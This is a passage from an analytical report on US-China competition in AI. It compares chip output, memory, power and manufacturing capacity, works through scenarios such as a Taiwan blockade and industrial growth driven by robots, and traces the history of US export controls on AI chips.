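Finally, manufacturers put the chips into servers and racks, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install them in data centres. A data centre can be built in a year or two if there is enough electricity. Akimitsu gives the cloud market a score of only 1,410, against 8,100 for advanced packaging. A rival trying to cut off the supply of AI would therefore have more success targeting the factories than the companies that use the chips.

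### How many chips Nvidia and Huawei make

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department put it at 200,000 chips, the research firm Bernstein at 700,000 and the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis at 805,000. Epoch AI uses about 800,000, compared with 4.5 million for Nvidia. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. That would explain most of the difference, because a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip that year, revealed South Korean memory and a processor made by TSMC.

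Bernstein and SemiAnalysis also disagree about the mix of 910Cs and weaker 910Bs. Bernstein assumes equal numbers of each, while SemiAnalysis assumes about four times as many 910Cs as 910Bs. This matters more than their disagreement about the total, because a 910C does about twice as much work as a 910B. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do. By this measure, Bernstein's figures come to about 390,000 H100 equivalents and SemiAnalysis' to about 560,000.

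Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cites a plan for 600,000 Huawei chips, but that covers only the 910C. Half of the Huawei chips in Epoch's estimate are Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory than HBM because Huawei cannot get enough HBM.

Forecasts for 2027 depend on which sources of memory analysts include. Epoch expects Huawei to make slightly less than a million H100-equivalents even in 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. An Institute for Progress study, described in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, includes imported, smuggled and rented chips and expects the compute available to China to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027. US-designed chips would provide about 65% of this, leaving about 3.1 million for Chinese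 designs. Epoch's figures for Huawei and Cambricon from 2024 to 2026 add up to less than 1.8 million, so Chinese companies would have to make roughly 1.3 million in 2027. They could do this only if they continued to find memory outside China or used slower kinds.

### The yearly addition of compute

The usable compute added in a year is the number of new chips multiplied by their average performance and by the share of that performance that software puts to use. Epoch provides the first two numbers for 2026. Nobody has published a reliable share for Huawei, so the table uses assumed shares of 40% for Nvidia and 30% for Huawei, whose software is much less mature.

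| 2026 | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | 5.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Average performance, in H100s | 3.9 | 0.59 |
| Compute on paper, in H100s | 23 million | 0.88 million |
| Share put to use (assumed) | 40% | 30% |
| Usable compute, in fully used H100s | 9.2 million | 0.26 million |

Nvidia adds 26 times as much theoretical compute as Huawei, and 35 times as much after accounting for the share that each company's customers are assumed to use. Even if Huawei's customers used every operation their chips could perform, which nobody achieves, Nvidia would still be ahead by a factor of ten.

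A comparison of countries must also include the other chip designers. According to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Google, AMD and Amazon together shipped about half as much compute as Nvidia in the last quarter of 2025. If that ratio held in 2026, American designers would together add about 34 million H100-equivalents. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, equivalent to perhaps 130,000 H100s, which would bring China's total to about one million H100-equivalents, or one thirty-fourth of the American total.

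The gap in the chips each country can use is smaller, because American designers sell worldwide and China uses many of their chips. Suppose US companies buy 60% of American-designed output and Nvidia's output grows steadily from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to the nearly 100 million that Epoch expects in 2028. The United States would then add roughly 43 million in 2027, against the 4.2 million that the Institute for Progress expects for China. The ratio is then closer to ten to one, though it depends on several guesses.

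The same study estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Copying is part of the reason the gap is so small. China also has enough chips to train a few very large models if it concentrates them, so the shortage may be a bigger problem for companies that want to run many experiments or serve millions of users.

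### What limits China

Memory is currently the tightest limit. If Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and would pair each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much compute, so its total compute would be almost 200 times as large. Huawei does much better than that because it still has foreign memory from a stockpile of about 13 million stacks, most of which Chinese firms acquired shortly before US controls began. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

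SemiAnalysis expects the Chinese memory maker CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in memory would then shrink from 73 times to 11 times. But its advantage in compute per gigabyte would grow to about nine times, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much total compute as Huawei could with Chinese HBM.

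Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is a further problem. A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect, and if defects are spread evenly, yield falls exponentially with area. In Epoch's example, a process with a 70% yield for phone chips of 137 square millimetres would have a yield of only 12% for chips of 800 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, the yield would be about 18% for each of the two large pieces of silicon in a 910C and about 35% for the smaller ones in the new Ascend 950. A wafer of the smaller pieces would therefore give about twice as much working silicon.

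The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that the chip Huawei plans for 2026 is weaker than its predecessor. Huawei seems to have accepted this so that SMIC could make more chips.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a more optimistic forecast for SMIC, in which it stops being the bottleneck as its advanced capacity grows from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. However, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that a wafer at SMIC takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. Slow production also delays corrections, because engineers learn whether a change worked only when the chips are finished.

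Lithography could become the main limit on Chinese AI chip production once memory production improves. To address this, Huawei is stacking two layers of transistors, a design it calls LogicFolding. It has started with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030. Nvidia expects to sell stacked chips in 2028, made with a process about twice as dense as Huawei's. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most about a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

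### What limits the United States

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes energy supply and transmission as the main constraints on new AI data centres outside China. One of Nvidia's current B300 chips is rated at about 1.4 kilowatts, and Epoch estimates that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. If all 5.9 million chips from 2026 required that much, they would need about 16 gigawatts, roughly the output of 16 large nuclear reactors. Not all of these chips will go to the United States, but those that do will add nothing to its compute until there is power to run them.

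Memory is also scarce for American designers. Epoch assumes that Nvidia uses about half the world's HBM in 2026. Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra chip had a terabyte of memory in early reports, but the company is now considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that the industry expects a severe shortage of chip-making capacity in 2027 that will last until at least mid-2028.

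Both shortages slow American growth, but they would have to be extreme to let China catch up. A power shortage would equalize the two companies' additions in 2026 only if it left 96% of Nvidia's chips without electricity. Dependence on Taiwan is a more serious weakness, because a single event could stop most of the supply at once.

### Larger clusters and cheaper power

Huawei responds to its critics by saying that customers buy systems rather than single chips. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) claims that Huawei's "super-nodes", which link many chips closely, can match the computing capacity of systems built on advanced Nvidia chips.

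Connecting more chips can make a single system more powerful, but it does not increase the total computing power a country can produce. Huawei's new SuperPoD connects 8,192 Ascend 950s and can do about 17 times as many 4-bit operations per second as an Nvidia rack with 72 B300s. A buyer could match that speed with about 1,200 B300s in 17 racks.

Large clusters also lose some of their computing power to communication. Within an Nvidia rack, every chip can send data to every other at full speed. A SuperPoD is too big for that, so its data travels through shared links that can become congested. The design suits mixture-of-experts models, for example, which have many parts but use only a few at a time. Huawei can spread these parts over thousands of chips because most of the messages between them are tiny. Training has gone less well. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model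 on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek still plans to run its models on Huawei chips, with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs (the version with HBM) to be installed in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half the number of 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. On paper, they equal about 80,000 H100s, which Nvidia produces in about 30 hours.

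Cheap electricity helps even less, because chips cost far more than the power they use. At eight cents a kilowatt-hour, a B300 and the equipment around it use about $8,000 of electricity in four years, while the chip costs roughly $40,000. A 950DT probably costs about $20,000, and it takes 6.75 of them to match the B300's peak arithmetic, which brings the cost to $135,000. A Chinese company with free electricity would therefore pay almost three times as much as an American one that paid for both chip and power.

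Huawei's chips compare better when memory speed matters more than arithmetic, as it often does when a model is producing text. Two 950DTs together have the same memory bandwidth as one B300 and cost about the same. Cheap power could give Chinese companies a price advantage in that kind of work, but only on as many chips as Huawei can make. Plentiful power helps China more than cheap power does, because it lets China install new chips as soon as they arrive.

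### A blockade or war over Taiwan

Taiwan imports almost all its energy, so a blockade could stop its chip factories without damaging them. Akimitsu argues that the main danger of a chokepoint is losing supply of an input altogether, because a higher price barely matters when the input is a small part of a product's cost. American companies could afford to pay much more for chips during a blockade, but hardly any would be for sale.

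TSMC's fabs in Arizona would replace little of the supply if this happened in 2027. The first can make processors for Nvidia's Blackwell generation but not for Rubin, and in 2025 its wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC says it will start production in 2027 or 2028 at the second fab, which can make chips of Rubin's class, and at the end of the decade at a third. Samsung and Intel could take over some orders, but designers would have to adapt their chips to a different process, which usually takes a year or more. TSMC's first plant in Japan and the one it is building in Germany are for older kinds of chips.

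By 2030 the United States would be less exposed to a loss of production in Taiwan. TSMC said in April 2025 that about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips would eventually be in Arizona. If the Arizona plants preserved 30% of Nvidia's projected 2028 output, Nvidia would still have almost 30 million H100-equivalents a year, compared with 12 to 18 million for Huawei in Epoch's optimistic case. The lead in production would fall from about seven to one to about two to one, and would also depend on South Korea continuing to supply memory.

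A blockade would hurt China too. TSMC makes the American-designed chips that Chinese companies import or rent abroad, and these account for about two-thirds of the compute China is likely to gain in 2027. China would be left with about 1.3 million H100-equivalents of its own, perhaps fewer if other countries stopped selling it materials and spare parts. It could retaliate by withholding minerals such as gallium, since it produces almost all of the world's gallium.

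In the first year of a blockade, China might well add more compute than the United States, but chips already in data centres would keep working. If US companies bought 60% of American-designed output in 2026, they would have about 20 million H100-equivalents from that year alone. At 1.3 million a year, China would need 15 years to match that. Epoch estimates that an AI chip lasts three to six years, so the United States would still be well ahead after a short blockade, but most of its current chips would have worn out after five years. A war that destroyed the fabs could disrupt supply for longer than a blockade, even if the fighting ended quickly, since TSMC took more than four years to bring its first Arizona fab into production. Capturing the fabs intact would not help China much if ASML and other foreign suppliers stopped servicing the machines.

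A blockade would also do little to stop a company that had already automated its research, unless the software feedback loop needed ever more chips. If China wanted to use Taiwan to prevent an American lead, it would have more reason to act before the chips were delivered and the new plants in Arizona opened than afterwards.

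## Factories and robots: whether manufacturing scale could outweigh a lead in software

AI-designed weapons and power stations add to a country's strength only once its factories have built them. China is far behind the United States in AI chips, but its manufacturing sector is much larger, which might make up for its weaker software. Its chances depend partly on the industrial feedback loop, in which AI-directed robots and factories build more robots, factories and chips, which are then used to build still more.

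### How factories could multiply

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, divide this loop into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which requires no new robots. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them, while other systems reorganised whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that individual workers would become about twice as productive, that better organisation would triple output, and that the number of manual workers could double as AI took over office jobs. Multiplied together, these gains would raise output 12-fold, which they round to 10. In a shorter post, also called *The Industrial Explosion*, they say this could happen within a few years.

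That seems optimistic. The estimates are based on today's gaps between average and top performers, and some of a top firm's advantage probably comes from better machinery, which advice can't supply. Davidson and Hadshar make some allowance for this. But doubling the workforce would also add little in a factory where every machine already has an operator.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Factories would make parts for each other's machines, so together they could reproduce the whole system, though no single robot would copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines on the scale of atoms, which could multiply faster because small things take less time to build. Davidson and Hadshar note that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and they think machines might eventually match that. This is very speculative, and a contest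 between states could be over before nanotechnology mattered.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots and factories could double in about a year with today's physical technology. One of their methods compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If it made only buildings and equipment, it would reproduce itself in about two years. They expect AI management to cut that time by a factor of two to four, though building delays would cancel some of the gain.

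Their other method, which they trust less, asks how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at the pace of a very good worker might do six times as much, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would mean building new factories in weeks, which now takes one or two years. Allowing for this, and for cheap AI labour in making the robots, they again estimate a doubling time of about a year. Their appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years".

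The first method treats all factories as interchangeable, although a drug plant cannot make robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, avoids this problem by using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. He calculates how fast these industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they produced, so a new steelworks counts only if other industries can supply its electricity, machines and robots. He estimates that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years including construction time. If the economy reinvested only half its output, output would double every 20 months.

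The start would be slower because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few robots and machine tools. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. For comparison, the world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). At that rate, the stock would double in eight years.

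Growth could also speed up. Davidson and Hadshar reason that robots would multiply twice as fast if they became twice as easy to make, and that this would happen after every one to five doublings. If this happened after every three doublings, and the first doubling took a year, nine doublings (about a 500-fold increase) would take just over five years instead of nine.

*AI Industrial Takeoff — Part 1*, a version of Binder's longer study, acknowledges that most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points of growth at best. Binder and these economists disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. He assumes that it can replace people in nearly all physical production, which would remove the labour shortage that limits ordinary growth. He argues that even if some tasks could not be automated and people still had to do one in 20, output could grow 20-fold before more workers were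 needed. That would require workers to move to the remaining tasks, and retraining millions of them would take years.

### What China and the United States can build today

The size of China's lead in manufacturing depends on the measure used. Value added is what a factory adds to the materials and parts it buys. *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026) cites World Bank figures that put shares of global manufacturing value added at about 28% for China and 17% for the United States. Gross output is the full value of what factories produce, so the same steel counts once when a mill sells it and again as part of a car. The Council on Competitiveness' *Global Manufacturing Power Is Concentrating* (2025) puts China's share of output at 35%, nearly three times the American share. Gross output probably overstates China's lead somewhat, because so many of its factories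 supply one another.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing, value added | 28% | 17% |
| Share of world manufacturing, gross output | 35% | 12% |
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 |
| Industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2025 | 193 | 323 |
| Share of commercial shipbuilding by tonnage, 2024 | over 50% | about 0.1% |
| Electricity generating capacity added in 2024 | about 430 GW | about 50 GW |

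The gap between China and the United States is narrowest in advanced industries. ITIF's *China Now Produces Nearly One-Quarter of Global Output in Advanced Industries* (2026) gives China 24.9% of world output in these industries and the United States 22.3%. But that total includes IT services, which are America's strongest sector and of little use for building robots. China has the larger share in every advanced industry except IT services, pharmaceuticals and "other transportation".

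China's share of world manufacturing is no longer rising quickly. VoxEU's *China is the world's sole manufacturing superpower* found that it had stagnated at about a third of world output. A later update by the economist Baldwin, *Is China Still the World's Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?*, dates the levelling off to about 2015 and finds a gain of nearly half a percentage point for the United States between 2020 and 2022. There is no sign of a large decline, since the Chinese state news agency Xinhua still claims nearly 30% of value added for 2025 (Lyu and Chen, 2026, *China's industrial progress opens doors for the world*).

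China installs nine times as many industrial robots a year as the United States, but the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* shows that American factories have more robots per employee. Chinese factories therefore have more human work left to automate. Chinese companies supplied 55% of the robots installed in China in 2025, so the country could keep automating with its own machines if foreign suppliers withdrew.

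Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives an estimate of 19,100 worldwide, with over 97% from Chinese makers. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) cites a different research firm's count of over 22,000. Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports a Chinese industry body's claim of more than 40,000 for China alone. All these figures are small compared with the more than 100 million people who work in Chinese factories. UDN's *大陸人形機器人占全球出貨逾97% 智元超車宇樹登市占第一* (2026) reports that few humanoids are yet doing real commercial or production work.

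The firm behind the lowest count expects shipments to grow from 60,000 in 2026 to half a million in 2030, doubling about every 16 months. That is close to the pace in Binder's model, but it is much easier to sustain while production is tiny and factories can take motors, batteries and workers from other industries.

China's advantage is largest in ships and small drones. In November 2025, US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year and wanted at least a million within two to three years. He thought Russia and Ukraine were each making about four million a year and that China could probably make more than twice as many. Comparing the Army's purchases with other countries' production is inexact, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

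China added nearly nine times as much generating capacity as America in 2024, but most of it was solar, which produces nothing at night. The increase in electricity generated was roughly five times America's.

### When faster growth beats a larger base

Suppose one industrial base starts three times as large as another and doubles every 12 months, while the smaller one doubles every 8. Measured in multiples of the smaller base's starting size, after *t* years the larger base is 3 · 2^*t* and the smaller is 2^(1.5*t*). They are equal when 2^(0.5*t*) = 3, which gives *t* = 3.17 years, or 38 months, when both have reached 27.

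In general, if the larger base starts *R* times as large, the smaller one overtakes it after

*t* = log₂*R* / (12/*s* − 12/*l*) years

where *s* and *l* are the doubling times of the smaller and larger bases in months. The table gives the results for a starting ratio of 3, as in gross output, and of 1.65, as in value added.

| Larger base doubles every | Smaller base doubles every | Overtaken after, if 3 times as large | Overtaken after, if 1.65 times as large |
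|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 1.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 12 months | 8 months | 3.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 10 months | 8 months | 5.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 12 months | 10 months | 7.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 12 months | 12 months | never | never |

The larger industrial base can keep its lead for years even if it grows more slowly than its rival. If the larger base doubles every 12 months and the smaller one every 10, the smaller one needs almost eight years to catch up, by which time the larger one would have grown about 240-fold. Shortages or new technology would almost certainly have changed both doubling times before then.

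A software leader would therefore need a large advantage in speed, and the source of that advantage isn't obvious. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, the longer study behind Binder's essay, finds similar maximum growth rates for other rich countries, because all industrial economies use much the same production methods. Better AI could change this by finding better methods. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* estimates that cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other changes would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. A leader that used these methods while its rival kept the old ones could be in the position of the smaller base in the example.

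But the rival may learn the methods too. If it does after one year, the larger base is still 2.1 times as large as the smaller one, and the ratio then stays the same. To win, the leader has to stay ahead in production methods for the full 38 months.

A head start has a similar effect. Binder notes that if economies double every year, a state that starts two years early has four times the production of an otherwise equal rival. Against a rival three times its size, the state would need a 19-month head start to draw level. The four-month lead from the earlier example of automated research would reduce the rival's advantage only from 3 times to about 2.4 times.

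How much each country saves could matter as much as its software. In Binder's model, reinvesting only half of output lengthens the doubling time from 12 months to 20. If the same proportion holds with better software, a software leader that could double every 8 months with full reinvestment would take about 13 months with half. A rival with worse software that reinvested everything and doubled every 12 months would grow slightly faster. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in industrial growth, and whether one could lose the race to AGI but still win industrial dominance. One way that might happen is by forcing people to consume less for a few years.

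### Why software might settle the contest first

The software feedback loop should start earlier and run faster than the robotics one. Davidson and Hadshar argue that AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than physical work and leaves more data for AI to learn from. A company can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as it has trained it, but factories would need years to make millions of humanoid robots after somebody perfects one. AI algorithms become twice as efficient every year or less, while Davidson and Hadshar think robots take one to four years.

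A leader might use this time to close the industrial gap without many robots. If better management tripled the leader's output, that alone would offset a rival's threefold advantage, provided the rival got none of the benefit. A wide enough software lead might also produce new manufacturing technology that makes existing factories much less important. The leader could also use its AI to stop the rival from catching up, for example through cyberattacks on the rival's industry.

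All of this takes time that a leader in software may not have. Factories would have to reorganise within months, and Davidson and Hadshar concede that regulation and the limits of people's ability to adapt would slow them down. The argument is much stronger if the software lead lasts for years, or if a few months of very fast progress produce something that works without new factories.

### What could give the manufacturing power time to catch up

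Testing is one delay that more intelligence may not remove. Davidson and Hadshar accept that some technologies might not advance faster until the industrial loop has begun, because experiments need physical equipment. An AI system could propose a thousand new battery designs in an afternoon, but somebody would have to charge and discharge the batteries for months to find out how long they last. A country with more laboratories, workshops and suppliers could test more designs at once.

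It would also learn more from production. If the cost of robots halves with every three doublings of cumulative output, as Davidson and Hadshar suggest for the economy as a whole, a country that has made 97 robots for every three made elsewhere has gone through five more doublings. Its robots would cost a little less than a third as much. In practice the difference would be smaller, because rivals can buy the robots and take them apart.

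In late July 2026, the United States made even that harder for its own companies by banning imports of new Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots and some of their components, citing national security and cybersecurity. The ban protects American robot makers and removes a possible route for spying, but it also denies American factories the cheapest machines for starting the loop.

Materials give China leverage over the American side of the loop. The motors in a robot's joints usually contain strong magnets, and Rhodium Group finds that China's control over raw materials, magnets and batteries would allow it to hold back American production of robots and autonomous vehicles. Binder doesn't think minerals would limit growth, because mining is only about 1% of output and the economy could afford much higher costs. But that argument is about how much is in the ground, and an American factory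 could still run out of magnets if its only supplier stopped selling to it. A replacement for that supplier would take time to build.

Some materials may be hard for everyone to obtain. One reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff — Part 1* calculated that matching the world's current gold and silver production by extracting the metals from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Factories would use less of both metals as prices rose, but electronics need some gold.

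Energy and permits seem more likely to slow the United States than China. New robot factories would have to compete with data centres for scarce American power. Rhodium recommends faster permits and grid connections. Binder thinks regulation would delay growth without stopping it, because robot builders would move from a strict US state to a permissive one next door, and a country that refused robots would see others grow richer. He also argues in an interview, Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, that competition makes restraint hard to sustain. But if the US software lead is only a few months, a delay of a year or two would be enough for China's larger manufacturing base to outweigh it.

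China has its own bottleneck in chips, which robots need to see and plan. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* suggested advanced chips could be the main obstacle to doubling every year, though he doubted they would prevent fast growth altogether. If each robot needed the equivalent of one Nvidia H100, ten million robots would use about ten years of Chinese-designed chip production at the 2026 rate. Simpler robots would need much less, and several could share a chip, but a country short of chips would still have to choose between running robots and training models.

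The United States could also compensate for its smaller manufacturing base through allies. According to World Bank figures reported by Aris, the United States, the eurozone and Japan together have about 37% of world manufacturing, compared with China's 28%. Rhodium argues that only such a coalition can match China's scale. But the allies would have to pool their markets and factories, and the German or Japanese government might not want to do this to secure American dominance. Without most of Europe, the coalition could fall short of China's output, since CSIS's *Measuring China's Manufacturing Might* finds that China produced more in 2023 than the United States, Japan and Germany combined.

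If the software lead is only a few months, the side with the larger industrial base probably has the advantage in anything that factories must build in quantity. A lead of several years would shift the advantage to the software leader, unless the other side could copy its methods.

### What this means for military strength

Binder expects military power to depend on industrial output even more than it does now, because an automated economy could make weapons without defence workers and use them with fewer soldiers. A small country with many robots could then have more firepower than a populous one without them.

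Better designs can make up for smaller numbers, but the gain in quality may have to be much larger than the shortfall in numbers. In a simple model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, every weapon can fire at every enemy weapon, and a force's strength is the quality of each weapon multiplied by the square of the number of weapons. A side with a third as many drones would need each one to be nine times as effective to fight on equal terms. If the drones fought one against one, they would need to be only three times as effective. Real battles fit neither case exactly, and a side that can hide its drones or jam the enemy's may do better than the model suggests.

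The value of a short software lead also depends on the type of weapon. Factories can turn a new drone design into thousands of copies within months, so a short lead in drones might matter if the leader had the factories. A large warship takes years to build, and a rival could copy the design before the first one sailed. Some improvements, such as better targeting software, need no factories because they could go into missiles and aircraft that a state already has. This favours the United States as long as its existing forces are strong, but the advantage would shrink in a long war as both sides used up their weapons and had to replace them.

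An industrial race would be easier to observe than a software race, because satellites can photograph new factories, shipyards and power stations. In the example of the two bases, the government with the larger base could see the other gaining on it long before the 38 months were over. After 18 months, its industry would still be almost 1.8 times as large as the other's. If it expected to lose that advantage, it would have the same reason as Old to attack while it was still ahead.

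## US export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to slow China's progress in AI by restricting exports of AI chips and the machines that make them. Export controls give a government that fears being overtaken a way to slow its rival without attacking it. The United States has revised the rules repeatedly, often because Chinese companies had found a legal way to get the computing power they wanted.

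### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence. For AI chips it uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Chips usually run half as fast when the numbers are twice as long, so TPP hardly depends on which length the manufacturer advertises.

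Sellers must apply for a licence to export chips above the threshold to China or another restricted country. BIS reviews applications either with a presumption of denial, in which case it almost always refuses, or case by case. It also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, including those that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

The seller must also find out who will use the chips. It breaks the law if it sells to a buyer in, say, Malaysia knowing that the buyer will send them on to China, and deliberately avoiding the truth counts as knowing it. American officials can visit the buyer to check, though a visit only shows where the servers are that day. Since 2022, the United States has been able to tighten restrictions on companies whose governments block such visits, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

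Exporting chip-making machines also requires a licence. BIS included them in its first rule, and *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the list a year later. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more foreign-made equipment. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese firms had rushed to stockpile in anticipation. Controls on machines probably matter more in the long run than controls on chips, because one machine can help make chips for many years. Machines are also harder to smuggle. An advanced lithography machine is about as big as a bus and needs regular servicing by its manufacturer's engineers.

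### Thresholds and the chips designed to fit under them

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, restricted chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 narrowly exceeded the first limit and exactly met the second. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its connection slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Both were legal to sell in China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

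A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the rule, with effect from 17 November 2023. It dropped the connection test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. It also set lower limits for chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without these limits, a company could have split a banned chip into several small ones and sold them together. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 needed a licence if its density was at least 1.6, as did one with a TPP of 1,600 if its density was at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, avoided both limits because its TPP of 2,368 was too low for the first and its density of about 2.9 was too low for the second.

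| Rule | Main limit | Chips just inside it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 together with a 600 GB/s connection | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800, or less for dense chips | H20 |
| January 2026 | Licences possible below a TPP of 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth | H200, AMD MI325X |
| November 2026 | 12 million TPP of rented compute | About 750 H100s or H200s together |

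The H20 also exposed a flaw in the measure. It had less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, but its faster memory made it well suited to generating text. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to export the H20. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

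On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the government received 25%. BIS carried this out in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the TPP limit to fit chips they had already chosen. Exporters also had to have the chips tested in the United States, check their customers, and send China no more than half the volume of each chip that they sold to US customers.

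Few H200s seem to have reached China this way. HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) cites an August filing in which Nvidia said the Chinese government had restricted the sales the US government had licensed. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to control AI chips worldwide with its AI diffusion rule, which divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy almost freely, and arms-embargoed countries such as China could buy nothing. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), the dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel and Poland, faced national caps. The basic cap was 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though approved companies could get much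 more. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models.

The caps were meant to limit how many chips could leak to China through countries with weak enforcement. They also angered friendly governments, which had to ration chips among their own companies. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the rule's compliance date. The Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

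### Smuggling and shell buyers

For years, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China. He gave up that position when he testified to Congress in December 2026. In a closed session on 1 December, he conceded that smugglers had diverted American chips but did not specifically mention Nvidia's, according to a congressman cited in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Two days later, he publicly acknowledged that computers with restricted Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold to anyone it expected to divert them.

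The customer, Megaspeed, is a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). At $40,000 each, that would be up to 120,000 chips. Megaspeed denies diverting any to China, and investigators have not publicly shown how many, if any, went there.

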